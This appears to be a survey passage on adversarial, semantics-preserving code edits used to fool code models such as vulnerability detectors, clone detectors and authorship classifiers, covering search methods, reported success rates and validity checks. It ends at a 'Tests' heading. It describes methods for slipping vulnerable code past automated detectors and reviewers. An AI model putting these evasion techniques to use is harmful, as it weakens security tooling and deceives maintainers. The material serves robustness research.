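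A replacement for a literal can have the right value and still break the surrounding code. Writing `2 + 3` for the 5 in `10 * 5` gives `10 * 2 + 3`, which is 23, so the editor must add parentheses. In Python, `10 / 2` equals 5 but is a floating-point number, so `range(10 / 2)` crashes where `range(5)` works. Splitting the string in `"count".upper()` gives `"co" + "unt".upper()`, which capitalises only the second part.

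Adding 0 to text causes an error in Python and appends the character 0 in Java. Even with numbers, some neutral elements can change the result. For example, if `x` is floating-point infinity, `x * 0` is NaN ("not a number"), so adding it to `x` also gives NaN. Since NaN is not greater than 0, a version of `count_pos` with this edit would no longer count infinity as positive.

Swapping the operands of `"un" + "do"` produces a different string. Python programs usually don't declare types, so a tool has to infer what `a` and `b` hold before it can safely swap them in `a + b`. *Programmable Distributions of Semantics-Preserving Variants for Evaluating Code Agents* describes a tool that swaps operands only if it can infer a suitable type for both. It never swaps the operands of `and` or `or`, because the first often prevents an error in the second. `len(xs) > 0 and xs[0] > 0` works on an empty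 list, but the swapped version crashes.

Swapping the two numbers in a floating-point addition is safe, but reordering a longer sum can change how the numbers are grouped, and so change the result. Computers store most decimal fractions approximately and round after every floating-point addition, so `(0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3` gives 0.6000000000000001 while `0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3)` gives 0.6. Python adds from left to right, so `0.1 + 0.2 + 0.3` and `0.2 + 0.3 + 0.1` also give different results. The difference is tiny, but it can change the result of a later test such as `total == 0.6`.

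Integers have no rounding errors, but in many languages they can overflow. The tests `x > 0` and `x + 1 > 1` always agree in ordinary arithmetic and for Python integers. In Java, if `x` is 2,147,483,647, the largest `int`, `x + 1` wraps around to −2,147,483,648 and the second test fails, so a Java version of `count_pos` with this edit would miss that number. Regrouping a sum of Java integers is safe because the wrapped result is the same in any order. It is not always safe in C, because a new grouping can cause an overflow that the original avoided, and the C standard leaves the result of overflow in ordinary signed integers undefined.

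### Loops

A `for` loop in Java or C has an initial step, a condition and an update, such as `i++`, that runs after each pass. To convert it to a `while` loop, an editor moves the initial step in front of the loop and the update to the end of the body. Python's `for` loops go through the items of a collection instead, so converting `count_pos` takes an explicit position `i`:

```python
def count_pos(xs):
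    n = 0
    i = 0
    while i < len(xs):
        x = xs[i]
        if x > 0:
            n += 1
        i += 1
    return n
```

The rule requires that the body contain no `continue` belonging to the loop, since `continue` skips the rest of the current pass. Suppose the original function had skipped unwanted numbers like this:

```python
    for x in xs:
        if x <= 0:
            continue
        n += 1
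```

The same conversion gives:

```python
    i = 0
    while i < len(xs):
        x = xs[i]
        if x <= 0:
            continue
        n += 1
        i += 1
```

On `[5, -2, 7]`, the new loop counts the 5, reaches −2 and never moves past it, because `continue` skips `i += 1`. Xu, Deng and colleagues describe the same danger in converting Java loops in *Characterizing Robustness in Semantic Code Clone Detection* (2026). Their tool rejects loops whose control flow it cannot handle.

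An editor can also repair such loops by copying the update in front of every `continue`. *AST-Based Automated Elimination of break and continue Statements in Java Code* (2026) describes a method that removes the `continue` instead. It sets a variable, say `keep`, to true at the start of each pass, replaces `continue` with `keep = false`, and puts the remaining statements inside `if (keep)`. The update can then go at the end of the body, outside that block.

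The version of `count_pos` with `i` still works on fewer inputs than the original, because it needs a collection with numbered positions and crashes on a set. *Programmable Distributions* avoids this by fetching each item with `next` at the top of a `while True` loop and leaving the loop when no items remain. A `continue` then still moves on to the next item. The tool skips the edit if the program redefines `next`.

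Converting a `while` loop to a `for` loop is easier, since the editor can leave the initial step and the update empty. Tidying the result can cause problems, though. Hort and colleagues found a published operation that moves a loop variable's declaration into the loop's header. In one C function, this left the variable undeclared in a second loop that also used it.

### Branches

To swap the branches of an `if`, an editor negates the condition and exchanges the two blocks. In `count_pos`, which has no `else`, one of the blocks is empty:

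```python
        if not (x > 0):
            pass
        else:
            n += 1
```

The new condition must be true exactly when the old one is false. Replacing `x > 0` with `x <= 0` instead of `not (x > 0)` fails when `x` is NaN, because both comparisons are false and the function would then count NaN as a positive number. Negating `a or b` also requires parentheses, because Python reads `not a or b` as `(not a) or b`.

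Splitting turns `if P and Q` into an `if Q` inside an `if P`. The condition `x > 0` in `count_pos` has no `and` to split, but an attacker can first replace it with `x >= 0 and x != 0`. If the original has an `else` block, the attacker must attach a copy to both `if`s. If only the outer `if` has a copy, nothing runs when P is true and Q is false.

To rewrite `if P or Q`, the editor tests P in an `if` and Q in an `elif`, and copies the block into both branches. Using a second `if` instead of `elif` would run the block twice whenever both conditions hold. With the condition `x > 0 or x > 10`, for example, the function would count 50 twice.

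Copying blocks makes the code longer, which compilers can avoid by jumping to a single copy. *CFGKAT* (2026), which presents a system of algebraic laws for programs with jumps, derives a rule for doing this with conditions of the form `(a and b) or c`. The two branches can be any well-formed code that does not already use the new jumps' labels, so one proof covers every such program.

### Reordering statements

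Two neighbouring statements can safely swap places if neither writes anything that the other reads or writes, and neither can crash, run forever, produce output or leave the function. No two statements in the original `count_pos` meet this condition, because `n = 0` has to come before the loop and the `return` has to come last. In the version with the `while` loop, `n = 0` and `i = 0` can swap places.

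Statements can depend on each other without sharing a variable name. If `xs` and `ys` are two names for the list `[5]`, running `ys[0] = 0` before `first = xs[0]` sets `first` to 0, and the reverse order sets it to 5. Whether two function calls are independent depends on the code of both functions and of everything they call.

Independence is also undecidable in general, as this function shows:

```python
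def flag(xs):
    n = 0
    if halts_within(H, w, len(xs)):
        n = 1
    m = n
    return m
```

An edit might move `m = n` in front of the `if`. If `H` never halts on `w`, the function returns 0 in either order. If `H` does halt, the original returns 1 on long enough lists, while the reordered version always returns 0. The move is therefore safe exactly when `H` never halts on `w`, which no algorithm can decide in general.

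Tools use conservative analyses instead, like the stricter test for `v += e`. Such an analysis might assume that every assignment inside a statement could run, and that an unknown function could change any data it can reach. If a conflict is still possible under these assumptions, the tool rejects the edit, so it would not reorder `flag` even if `H` never halts. Rath and colleagues do not rewrite `f() < x` as `x > f()` in C because `f` might change `x`, which also rules out cases where `f` is harmless.

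*Programmable Distributions* takes the same approach and skips any place where it cannot establish the side condition. This caution is reasonable because one edited version of a project contains thousands of rewrites, so even a rare exception would probably occur in it. When the researchers applied each of their 14 operations everywhere it was allowed in three Python projects, none of about 43,000 tests changed its outcome.

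### Equality saturation

Applying rewriting rules one at a time requires choosing an order, and each rewrite may remove an expression that another rule needed. Equality saturation avoids this by keeping the old expression and recording the new one as equal to it. As *HEC* (Yin, Song and colleagues, 2025) describes it, the procedure finds every place where a rule applies, adds the resulting equalities, and repeats until the rules produce nothing new.

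It stores the expressions in an e-graph, which sorts them into groups of equals. The operands of an operation are whole groups, so the e-graph doesn't need to write out every combination. Take the product of 20 sums

$$(a_1+b_1)(a_2+b_2)\cdots(a_{20}+b_{20})$$

and the single rule that the operands of a sum can change places. Each sum has two forms, so there are $2^{20}$, or 1,048,576, ways to write the product. The e-graph represents all of them by storing just 20 additional sums. It can even represent infinitely many expressions. After the rule that `a` equals `a + 0`, the group containing `a` also contains "a member of this group plus 0", which covers `a + 0`, `(a + 0) + 0` and so on.

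Some rules never stop producing new groups. For whole numbers in Python, `x > y` is equivalent to `x + 1 > y + 1`, and applying this rule repeatedly gives `x + 2 > y + 2`, `x + 3 > y + 3`, and so on. *Semantic foundations of equality saturation* (2025) proves that no algorithm can always tell whether the procedure will stop. For one starting expression, the question is as hard as the halting problem. Whether it stops for every starting expression is complete for Π⁰₂, the same level of difficulty as program equivalence. In practice, a user can set a limit on time or size.

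An attacker could use an e-graph to hold far more candidates than a plain list could. Finding the most misleading one would still be difficult. Picking the best expression from an e-graph is easiest when an expression's score is the sum of its parts' scores, and a model's loss is not such a sum. The method also assumes that identical expressions have equal values, but two calls to `next(it)` can return different values.

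An e-graph is also limited by its rules, since a chain of the same rules, used in either direction, could reach everything in it. Yin and colleagues ran into this limit with loop tiling, which divides one loop into an outer loop over blocks and an inner loop over the items in each block. The block size and the new variable names vary between programs, so no single fixed pattern covers them all. The team's equivalence checker instead generates extra rules for the programs it compares.

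### Effects on code models

In early experiments, some of these operations did little harm. Ramakrishnan and colleagues attacked code2seq with one type of edit at a time and measured its F1 score, which runs from 0 to 100 and falls when a model gives wrong answers or misses right ones. The score was 41.4 before the attacks. It fell by 0.5 points when they replaced `true` and `false` with equivalent expressions, and by 0.4 when they unrolled `while` loops, which means writing out one pass separately. Inserting print statements lowered the score by 10.2 points. One likely reason is that an attacker can choose misleading words for a print statement but has no such choice when unrolling a loop.

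Xu and colleagues found much larger effects on clone detectors. They tested 14 detectors with 51 operations and chose the edits without using the detectors' answers. On Java solutions to programming contest problems, reordering code lowered the F1 score of CodeBERT by only 0.1 points, although it changed 90% of the programs. Replacing code with an equivalent form lowered the score by 29 points, and adding or removing redundant code lowered it by 74.

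The same edit can affect two models very differently. Converting `for` loops to `while` loops lowered CodeBERT's score on these programs by 0.9 points, but it lowered the score of ASTNN, a detector that reads syntax trees, by 69.8. General-purpose language models were also affected. With all 51 operations combined, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash's score fell from 98.5 to 57.6.

Coding agents that work on whole projects seem to be less sensitive. For each test, *Programmable Distributions* applied three randomly chosen operations, which could include adding dead code, and asked an agent to fix a known problem. The success rate fell by at most 6.7 percentage points, and the fall was statistically significant in 6 of 16 combinations of model, agent software and benchmark. Successful attempts used up to 23% more tokens. Some agents noticed the odd code and restored the original from the project's history.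 The edits were random, so these figures do not measure what a deliberate attacker could achieve.

### Attacks on vulnerability detectors

In an early attack on vulnerability detectors, Li, Tang and colleagues (2021) used Tigress, an existing tool that rewrites C code, to apply eight transformations to 6,803 programs (*Towards Making Deep Learning-based Vulnerability Detectors Robust*). One transformation split a function in two. In the example they give, it also turned a `for` loop into a `while` loop and replaced arrays with pointers. The detector SySeVR missed 9.9% of vulnerable examples originally and 68.1% on a test set that included the rewritten programs. The researchers relied on Tigress to preserve behaviour and checked by hand that 200 programs were still vulnerable, which took about 105 hours.

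Code like this might not get past a human reviewer. In the same example, Tigress named one of the new functions `_1_ff_j2k_dwt_init_ff_j2k_dwt_init_split_1`. Rath and colleagues designed NatGVD for an attacker who submits vulnerable code to a public project and must get it past both an automatic detector and the project's maintainers.

NatGVD targets detectors that represent a function as a graph, such as one showing which statements can follow each other and where each value goes. Renaming a variable barely affects such a graph. NatGVD instead converts loops, negates and splits conditions, turns comparisons around, writes out shorthand such as `k += 3`, and breaks long calculations into steps. Most of these edits change conditions and loops that the program uses. Rath and colleagues expect this to help against defences that discard irrelevant code, since a condition often controls the vulnerable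 lines.

The attacker sees only whether the detector flags a function, not its confidence score. NatGVD parses the function, finds the places where each operation is allowed, and produces a separate version for each. It then applies operations in pairs, or one operation at every suitable place. This is fast because it does not depend on the detector's answers. NatGVD produced 26,947 of these combined versions from 178 vulnerable functions in under six minutes.

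Rath and colleagues started with vulnerable functions that each detector had correctly flagged, and measured how often the edits made it miss them.

| Detector | Uses graphs | Single edits | All edits and combinations |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReVeal | Yes | 39.3% | 53.0% |
| ReGVD | Yes | 27.7% | 36.0% |
| Devign | Yes | 17.7% | 33.3% |
| UniXcoder | During training | 7.3% | 13.5% |
| LineVul | No | 1.8% | 2.1% |

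Negating conditions was the most consistent operation, with some success against all five detectors. Converting `for` loops to `while` loops worked 37.3% of the time against ReVeal and never against UniXcoder or LineVul. The low rates for LineVul suggest that the attack depends on the graphs, but LineVul and UniXcoder were tested on a different dataset from the other three detectors.

The evidence that the edits look natural is weaker. Ten participants, all with programming experience, saw short examples of the operations and found them natural, although four would not have split conditions that way themselves. But the edited functions had on average twice as many lines as the originals, which a maintainer reviewing a whole function might notice.

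Two defences reduced the attack's success rate. A majority vote among ReVeal, ReGVD and Devign lowered it to 16.9%, but produced 56% more false alarms than ReGVD alone. Training ReGVD on about 21,000 edited examples, which nearly doubled its training data, lowered the rate from 47.5% (19 functions) to 7.5% (3 functions) on a separate test set of only 40 functions.

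## Searching within the allowed operations

An attacker who uses only a list of safe operations doesn't have to check equivalence, but still has a huge number of programs to choose from. Ramakrishnan and colleagues define a k-adversary as an attacker who may apply a sequence of k operations from a fixed list. Their list has eight operations, which gives $8^5$ = 32,768 sequences of five.

Most operations also need a name or a piece of text. If a function has $n$ parameters and the attacker can take new names from a vocabulary $V$, there are roughly $|V|^n$ ways to rename them. The models in this study have a vocabulary of 15,000 words, so three parameters allow about 3.4 trillion renamings. Seven of the eight operations need one word from the vocabulary and the eighth needs none, so the attacker has up to 7 × 15,000 + 1 = 105,001 choices at each step. Over five steps, this comes to

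$$105{,}001^5 \approx 1.3 \times 10^{25}$$

possibilities. Trying them all at a billion per second would take about 400 million years, and the count leaves out the choice of place, such as which variable to rename.

### How hard the search can be

Ramakrishnan and colleagues prove that the k-adversary's problem is PSPACE-hard, meaning that it is at least as hard as every problem in the class PSPACE. This class contains the yes-or-no problems that an algorithm can solve using memory that grows no faster than some fixed power of the input's length. Nobody knows a fast algorithm for any PSPACE-hard problem.

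The proof starts from a known PSPACE-hard problem, which is to decide whether there is a string that every finite automaton in a given set accepts. A finite automaton is a simple machine with a fixed number of states. It reads a string one letter at a time, and its current state and the letter determine its next state. It accepts the string if it ends in one of certain chosen states.

To turn it into a question about edits, the proof uses a program with one variable for each automaton, set to that automaton's starting state. For two automata, the program could be:

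```python
a = 0
b = 0
```

One of the attacker's two operations does nothing. The other takes a letter and replaces each assigned value with the state that the corresponding automaton would move to on that letter, so a sequence of operations spells out a string. The loss is 1 if every variable holds an accepting state and 0 otherwise. The attacker can therefore achieve a loss of 1 exactly when there is a string of at most k letters that all the automata accept.

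For example, suppose there is only one letter, `a` counts letters modulo 2, `b` counts them modulo 3, and the automata accept at `a = 1` and `b = 2`. The pair of values goes from (0, 0) to (1, 1), (0, 2), (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 2), so the attack takes five steps. In general, $m$ automata with at most $n$ states each have at most $n^m$ combined states. The shortest string that they all accept never passes through the same combined state twice, so the proof sets $k = n^m$.

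The number of edits needed can be very large. Ten automata that count modulo the first ten prime numbers have only 129 states between them, but it can take 6,469,693,229 steps until all ten accept at once. Real attackers make only a few edits, and the theorem does not show that finding so few is hard. If the number of edits, k, is fixed at 5, the number of possible sequences grows only as the fifth power of the number of choices per step.

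The problem is also easier than PSPACE-hardness suggests if k can grow only in proportion to the program's length. If each edit adds a limited amount of code, a proposed sequence is quick to check by applying it and running the model. Deciding whether the attacker can reach a given loss is therefore in NP, the class of problems whose solutions are quick to check. For attacks of realistic length, this largely removes the contrast that Ramakrishnan and colleagues draw between code and images, for which finding adversarial examples is NP-complete.

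Finding an attack of that length can still be hard, even if the attacker may only rename variables. Suppose a program has one variable for each variable in a logical formula, and the attacker may give each a name starting with `t` or `f`. The model's output changes only if the formula is true when `t` stands for true and `f` for false. Finding an adversarial edit then means solving Boolean satisfiability, which is NP-complete. A neural network can evaluate such a formula, although nobody would train one to do so.

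Another problem with the operation in the PSPACE proof is that it does not always preserve behaviour. Changing `a = 0` to `a = 1` is harmless only if the rest of the program never uses `a`. The edits are safe in the program that the proof constructs because nothing there uses the variables. To count as semantics-preserving, the operation must be restricted to unused variables, and the proof works unchanged with that restriction.

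A safe list removes undecidability from the equivalence check, but the search can still be undecidable if k has no limit. Suppose a comment in the program records how far a simulation of `H` on `w` has got, and the only operation advances this record by one step. The operation is safe because comments do not affect what a program does. If the model's output changes only when the comment records that `H` has halted, the attacker can succeed exactly when `H` halts on `w`.

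### Filling in program sketches

Ramakrishnan and colleagues could not try every combination of operations and words, so their algorithm goes through the sequences of operations one by one but chooses the words by following the model's gradient.

For each sequence, the algorithm first applies the operations without choosing any words. The result is a program sketch, a program with blanks. Renaming `n` and adding a print statement turns `count_pos` into this sketch:

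```python
def count_pos(xs):
    print("BLANK_2")
    BLANK_1 = 0
    for x in xs:
        if x > 0:
            BLANK_1 += 1
    return BLANK_1
```

The algorithm then fills the blanks with words that should raise the model's loss and runs the model on the finished program. It keeps whichever program has produced the highest loss so far.

The gradient measures how much the loss would rise or fall if each number in the model's input changed slightly. Words are not numbers, so the algorithm represents each word as a list of 15,000 numbers, with a 1 in that word's position and 0 everywhere else. It puts a placeholder in each blank, runs the model once and works backwards through the model to compute the gradient. If $v$ is the list for a blank, the algorithm takes a step of size $\eta$ in the direction that raises the loss,

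$$v' = v + \eta\,\nabla_v L,$$

and fills the blank with the word that now has the largest number. Where a blank appears several times, like `BLANK_1`, it averages the gradients. It also gives different blanks different words so that they do not clash.

Using the gradient to rank all 15,000 words takes about as much computation as running the model a few times. But the ranking is only an estimate, because the gradient describes the effect of small changes, and replacing a word is a large change. The top-ranked word may not be the most harmful, and the algorithm can miss adversarial edits.

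The researchers tested the attack on code2seq and on seq2seq, which reads code as a sequence of words. Both models predict a method's name from its body. The F1 score compares the words in the predicted name with those in the correct one. Precision $P$ is the share of predicted words that are correct, recall $R$ is the share of correct words that the model predicted, and

$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R}.$$

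If the correct name is `count_pos` and the model predicts `count_list_items`, precision is 1/3 and recall is 1/2, so F1 is 0.4, or 40 on a scale from 0 to 100.

On one set of Java methods, seq2seq scored 37.8 and code2seq 41.4 before the attack. The table shows how many points each model lost to a single operation, depending on how the attacker chose the word.

| Operation | seq2seq, random word | seq2seq, gradient | code2seq, random word | code2seq, gradient |
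|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insert a print statement | 2.7 | 6.1 | 3.8 | 10.2 |
| Wrap the code in try-catch | 2.5 | 9.4 | 1.4 | 7.8 |
| Rename a parameter | 0.3 | 3.0 | 0.3 | 4.7 |
| Add dead code | 4.0 | 7.7 | 1.4 | 2.9 |
| Rename a local variable | 0.3 | 2.2 | 0.0 | 2.5 |
| Rename a field | 2.3 | 5.4 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| Replace `true` or `false` | 0.0 | 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.5 |
| Unroll a `while` loop | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.4 | 0.4 |

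The choice of word often mattered more than the choice of operation. Wrapping a method in a try-catch statement, which catches errors and passes them on, lowered code2seq's score by 1.4 points when the variable holding the error had a random name, and by 7.8 points when that name was chosen by gradient and the rest of the edit stayed the same.

A stronger attacker picks the most harmful of the eight operations for each program. This lowered code2seq's score to 29.5 with random words and to 24.6 with words chosen by gradient. Sequences of five operations lowered it to 24.4 with random words and 15.5 with the gradient, so one operation with a gradient-chosen word did about as much damage as five with random words. But for seq2seq, five operations with random words did more damage than one with a gradient-chosen word on three of the four datasets.

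The results for five operations probably understate what a full search could do. Ramakrishnan and colleagues tried only ten randomly chosen sequences, which took a little over three hours for 20,000 programs with code2seq. At that rate, trying all 32,768 possible sequences would have taken more than a year. As a check, they raised the number from 10 to 50 against a version of seq2seq they had trained to resist attacks. The score fell from 29.7 to 27.4, and each additional ten sequences lowered it by less. They concluded that the attack's strength "saturates very quickly". But 50 sequences are only 0.15% of the total, so the sample could easily have missed a few that are much more harmful, even if the conclusion holds for typical sequences.

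### Choosing where to edit

The gradient method comes from Yefet and colleagues, who changed only one name per program but searched more thoroughly for its replacement. After each gradient step, their attack tries the few highest-ranked names and computes a new gradient from each. Against code2vec, it tried two names at each point for two rounds, so at most six names per variable. The search took a few seconds at most. The attack's best success rate was 94% when any wrong answer counted and 89% when the attacker had chosen the wrong answer in advance. In the second case, the attack lowers the loss for the chosen answer instead of raising it for the correct one.

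This method requires the model's gradients, so an attacker normally needs a copy of the model. Yefet and colleagues point out that an attacker can instead train an imitation on the model's answers, search for an edit using the imitation, and hope that the edit also works on the original. The method also cannot choose between edits such as swapping two statements, because there is no list of numbers to adjust.

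Both of these attacks choose where to edit partly by chance or by trial and error. Srikant and colleagues use the gradient for this choice too. Their attack gives every possible place a number between 0 and 1 for whether to edit it, and every word a number for how strongly to favour it there. It adjusts these numbers by following the gradient, keeping the total for the places within the attacker's limit. Finally, it treats the numbers as probabilities and draws a set of edits from them.

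They tested this on 2,800 Python functions whose names seq2seq had predicted perfectly. The success rate is the share of correctly predicted words that the model gets wrong after the attack.

| How the attack chooses places | One place | Up to five places |
|---|---|---|
| At random, as Ramakrishnan and colleagues do | 19.9% | 37.5% |
| By gradient, places and words together | 23.3% | 42.0% |
| By gradient, places and words in turn | 23.2% | 43.5% |
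| In turn, with smoothing | 30.3% | 51.7% |

The loss can jump sharply when the numbers change slightly, so a single gradient is a poor guide. The attack therefore smooths the loss by averaging it over ten slightly shifted versions of the numbers. Smoothing raised the success rate more than choosing the places by gradient did. Allowing more places brought diminishing returns, and even with 20 the success rate was only about 60%.

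Choosing both places and words at random had no effect in this test, even with five edits. An effect of exactly zero is surprising, because a print statement with a random word lowered the same kind of model's score by 2.7 points in the Java experiment. The two studies used different programs and scoring, but these differences may not fully explain the discrepancy.

### Searches without gradients

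Random edits work much better if the attacker can make many attempts. Bielik and Vechev attacked models that predict the types of variables and expressions in JavaScript and TypeScript. Their method edits randomly chosen places and uses no information about which of them matter to the model, although they call it a greedy search, which usually means taking the best available step each time. For each prediction, they tried 1,000 versions with new names and 300 that also changed the code's structure. One model was right 88.2% of the time on the original programs, but it withstood all 1,300 attempts in only 44.9% of cases.

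This search needs only the model's predictions and can use any kind of edit. Bielik and Vechev make it more efficient by ruling out places in the program that cannot affect the prediction, which requires a model with a suitable structure. Some of their edits preserve the correct type but not the program's behaviour, so not every success is an adversarial edit in the strict sense.

If the model also reveals its probabilities, the attacker can tell whether an unsuccessful edit was a step in the right direction. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2020), in *Generating Adversarial Examples for Holding Robustness of Source Code Processing Models*, use this in a renaming attack based on Metropolis-Hastings sampling, a standard method for exploring a large set at random while favouring some of its members. The attack picks a variable or function at random, proposes a random new name that the program does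 not already use, and runs the model. If $C(x)$ is the probability that the model gives to the correct answer for program $x$, the attack accepts the new version $x'$ with probability

$$\min\left\{1,\ \frac{1-C(x')}{1-C(x)}\right\}.$$

Suppose the model gives the correct answer a probability of 90%. A renaming that lowers this to 80% doubles the chance of a wrong answer from 10% to 20%, so the attack always accepts it. A renaming that raises it to 95% halves the chance of a wrong answer from 10% to 5%, so the attack accepts it half the time. Accepting some worse renamings helps the search get past names that are better than their neighbours but still not good enough.

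The attack targeted two models that predict which of 104 programming problems a C or C++ program solves. It succeeded on 71.3% of programs against the first model and 92.1% against the second, although the second was more accurate on the original programs (98.2% versus 92.9%). In one example, it renamed `sushu`, romanized Chinese for "prime number", to `maxindex`. The first model had presumably learned to associate such names with particular problems.

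The experiment also shows why a list of safe operations is useful. Zhang and colleagues compared their method with an attack designed for ordinary language, which replaces words without regard to the rules of the programming language. That attack misled the first model on 92.5% of programs, but only 11.1% of those edited programs were valid code, so its real success rate was about 10%.

Looking one step ahead is less useful for edits to a program's structure, because a single edit may not change the model's scores at all. *Misleading Authorship Attribution of Source Code using Adversarial Learning* (Quiring, Maier and Rieck, 2019) faced this problem when attacking models that identify a program's author from its style. Its 36 operations give about 60 million sequences of five, which the researchers explored with Monte Carlo tree search.

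The search builds a tree in which each point is a version of the program and each branch is an edit. It repeatedly picks a version that looks promising or that it has rarely tried, applies several sequences of up to five further edits, and runs the model on the results. It records these scores at every version along the way. After a set number of rounds, it makes the edit whose branch has the best average score and continues from there. An edit that does nothing by itself can therefore score well because of the later edits it makes possible. The attacker needs the model's score for each author but no knowledge of how the model works.

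The attack was effective on C++ programs by 204 entrants in a programming competition. Two attribution models identified the author correctly at least 88% of the time before the attack and about 1% of the time after it. Most successful attacks added, removed or changed fewer than five lines in programs that averaged 74 lines. Making a program look like the work of a particular other person was harder, with success rates of 77% and 81% when the attacker had two samples of that person's code.

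Quiring and colleagues note that program equivalence is undecidable and say they made each operation "as semantics-preserving as possible". One operation replaces a C++ string, which can have any length, with an array of 1,000 characters, so the edited program can fail on longer input. They acknowledge that the two versions are not strictly equivalent. The search is guided only by the model's scores, so it does not avoid such edits.

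### Choosing names by how common they are

The attack by Springer and colleagues does not require running the model. A model such as code2seq learns a list of numbers, called an embedding, for each word in its vocabulary. It splits a variable's name into words and adds up the embeddings of the first five, so words with larger embeddings tend to have more influence on the result. The researchers found that most of these words are common in the training data, though they are not the most common ones. An attacker who knows roughly which words are common can therefore pick influential ones without seeing the embeddings.

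The attack renames one random local variable and works best when the new name is one word repeated five times, such as `valueValueValueValueValue`. With common words, this lowered code2seq's F1 score from 42.5 to 32.8. Picking words by the size of their embeddings, which requires access to the model, lowered it to 31.6. In Ramakrishnan and colleagues' study, using gradients to choose a local variable's new name had lowered the model's score by only 2.5 points.

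Springer and colleagues write that their method beats all the earlier gradient attacks except the one that picks the worst operation for each program. That is true of the version that uses embedding sizes, which lowered the model's performance by 10.9 points, compared with 10.2 for inserting a print statement. The version that uses only word frequency lowered it by 9.7 points, slightly less than the print statement did.

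Much of the effect comes from the repetition. In a test on methods with at least one local variable, using a common word once changed the score from 36.9 to 37.2, while using it five times lowered it to 23.1. Even a word chosen from the whole vocabulary lowered the score to 31.0 when repeated five times. The attack exploits the way code2seq adds up words, so there is no reason to expect it to work on a model that combines them differently. A human reader would notice such a name immediately.

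### Searches against language models

The attacks from 2019 to 2021 all targeted small models trained for a single task, so their success rates are weak evidence about current language models. Later work has reused several of their search methods.

As models got larger, researchers first paid more attention to how the new names look. ALERT, the attack in *Natural Attack for Pre-trained Models of Code* (2022), renames variables with natural-looking substitutes. It is described as a black-box attack, meaning one that uses only the target model's outputs. *Reassessing Code Authorship Attribution in the Era of Language Models* (2025) disputes this because ALERT gets its substitutes from the pre-trained model on which the target is based, so an attacker would need to know which model that is and have access to its internal functions.

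A simple renaming search appears in *Towards Effective Black-Box Adversarial Attacks on Deep Code Models* (2026). It tries every candidate name for every variable, makes the single most effective change, and then repeats the process with the variables it has not yet renamed. It stops when it succeeds, runs out of variables or goes a set number of rounds without progress. For ten variables with 30 candidate names each, this takes at most

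$$30 \times (10 + 9 + \dots + 1) = 1{,}650$$

runs of the model, compared with about $6 \times 10^{14}$ for every combination of names. The saving has a cost, since two names that mislead the model only in combination may never come up together. The search reduces this risk a little by carrying on for a few rounds even when the best available change makes things worse, while remembering the best program so far.

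Anyone with enough computing power can compute the gradients of a model whose weights are public, but not those of a closed model that people can use only through a company's servers. *Trust Me, I Know This Function* (2025) calls gradient-based search infeasible because modern language models do not expose their gradients, though this is true only of closed models. It uses a language model to look for misleading patterns instead. An attacker can also search on one model and use the result on others, as *Vulnerable Code Search* does with code search models.

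Genetic algorithms also search without gradients. They keep a collection of candidates, discard those that score badly, and produce new ones by altering and combining the rest. *Acoda* (2026) uses one to find edits that stop language models from analysing a program correctly, so that owners can protect their source code. It reports success rates of up to 70% in tests on seven widely used models, and edits found with one model often worked on others. These successes include cases where the model refused to analyse the code because the edit had triggered its safety training. A refusal is enough for an owner who wants to keep code private, but it would not help an attacker who wants a detector to label a vulnerable function as safe.

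Language models can also write the edited programs. *Reassessing Code Authorship Attribution in the Era of Language Models* gives GPT-4 a program and one of 28 prompts, each describing a transformation, and uses the results to attack models that identify a program's author. The attack requires no knowledge of the target model, and GPT-4 can make changes that would be tedious to program as fixed operations. But a prompt does not guarantee that the new program behaves like the old one, so the researchers had to check whether every program GPT-4 wrote still worked and contained the requested change.

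## Checking edited programs with tests, provers and language models

An operation that preserves a program's behavior in theory can still change it if the software that carries it out has errors. Hort and colleagues found that this happens often. They took 39 operations from the four publications in their survey that shared code for several operations on C or C++, and applied them to the C functions that CodeXGLUE uses for defect detection. They then read up to 20 edited functions for each operation. For 23 of the 39 operations, at least one edited function no longer behaved like the original.

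One tool's renaming operation skipped embedded assembly, the processor instructions that a C function can contain, so an instruction could still use a name that no longer existed. Another operation moved a loop variable's declaration into one loop and broke a second loop that needed it. Hort and colleagues attributed such errors to the change of dataset, since the original researchers had worked with different code. None of the operations from NatGen, a rewriting package that other researchers have reused, passed the inspection.

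The 23 operations each failed at least once, which doesn't mean that 59% of edits go wrong. The 16 operations that passed may not be safe either. If an operation breaks 14% of the functions it edits, there is a 5% chance that 20 randomly chosen results all look fine.

### What faulty edits do to reported success rates

An attack's success rate usually counts every edit that changed the model's output. Edits that also changed the program's behaviour should not count, so if the reported rate is 60% and a tenth of the successes changed the program's behaviour, the real rate is 54%. The search can increase the share of these invalid edits. For example, if an edit accidentally removes the flaw that a vulnerability detector was flagging, the detector's score should fall, and a search that keeps whatever lowers the score will favour such edits.

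Excluding faulty edits lowers the success rates of some attacks much more than others. Hort and colleagues did not recompute the success rates of published attacks, but when they applied the 16 remaining operations, two defect detectors still changed their predictions in 49% of cases, so faulty edits don't fully explain why models are fragile. (Both detectors were already weak, with accuracies of 65% and 62% on data in which 54% of functions are not vulnerable.) The attack in *Towards Effective Black-Box Adversarial Attacks on Deep Code Models* had success rates of 97.83% to 98.82% on vulnerable programs that can be run, and these fell only to 96.35% to 97.62% when the edited program also had to behave as before. The word-replacing attack that Zhang and colleagues tested lost most of its successes once invalid programs no longer counted.

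Some attack papers check a sample by hand. Rath and colleagues compiled all the files that NatGVD had produced from one dataset, and two of them read 100 edited files covering every operation and judged all 100 equivalent to the originals. That is reassuring, but the result is compatible with an error rate of up to about 3%, and the rate for any single operation could be higher because each accounted for only some of the files.

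### Checking each result

An attacker or tester can take a proposed edit from any source, such as a language model or a random search, and check that particular result against the original program instead of trusting a list of edits. Compiler researchers call this translation validation. It requires trust in the checker but not in the source of the edit.

A checker can wrongly accept an edit that changes the program's behaviour (a bad edit) or wrongly reject one that preserves it (a good edit). Rejecting a good edit does the attacker little harm, since there are usually more candidates, but accepting a bad one gives a worthless result. Suppose 10% of proposed edits are bad, and a checker accepts 5% of the bad edits and 80% of the good ones. Out of 1,000 proposals, it accepts 5 bad edits and 720 good ones, so about 0.7% of the accepted edits are bad. If bad edits mislead the model three times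 as often as good ones, they make up about 2% of the attack's successes.

| Checker | Can it accept a program that behaves differently? | Can it reject an equivalent program? |
|---|---|---|
| Tests | Yes, if no test input reveals the difference | Rarely, for example if a slow program runs out of time |
| Prover | No, if its rules and its model of the language are correct | Yes, infinitely many |
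| Language model | Yes | Yes |

### Tests

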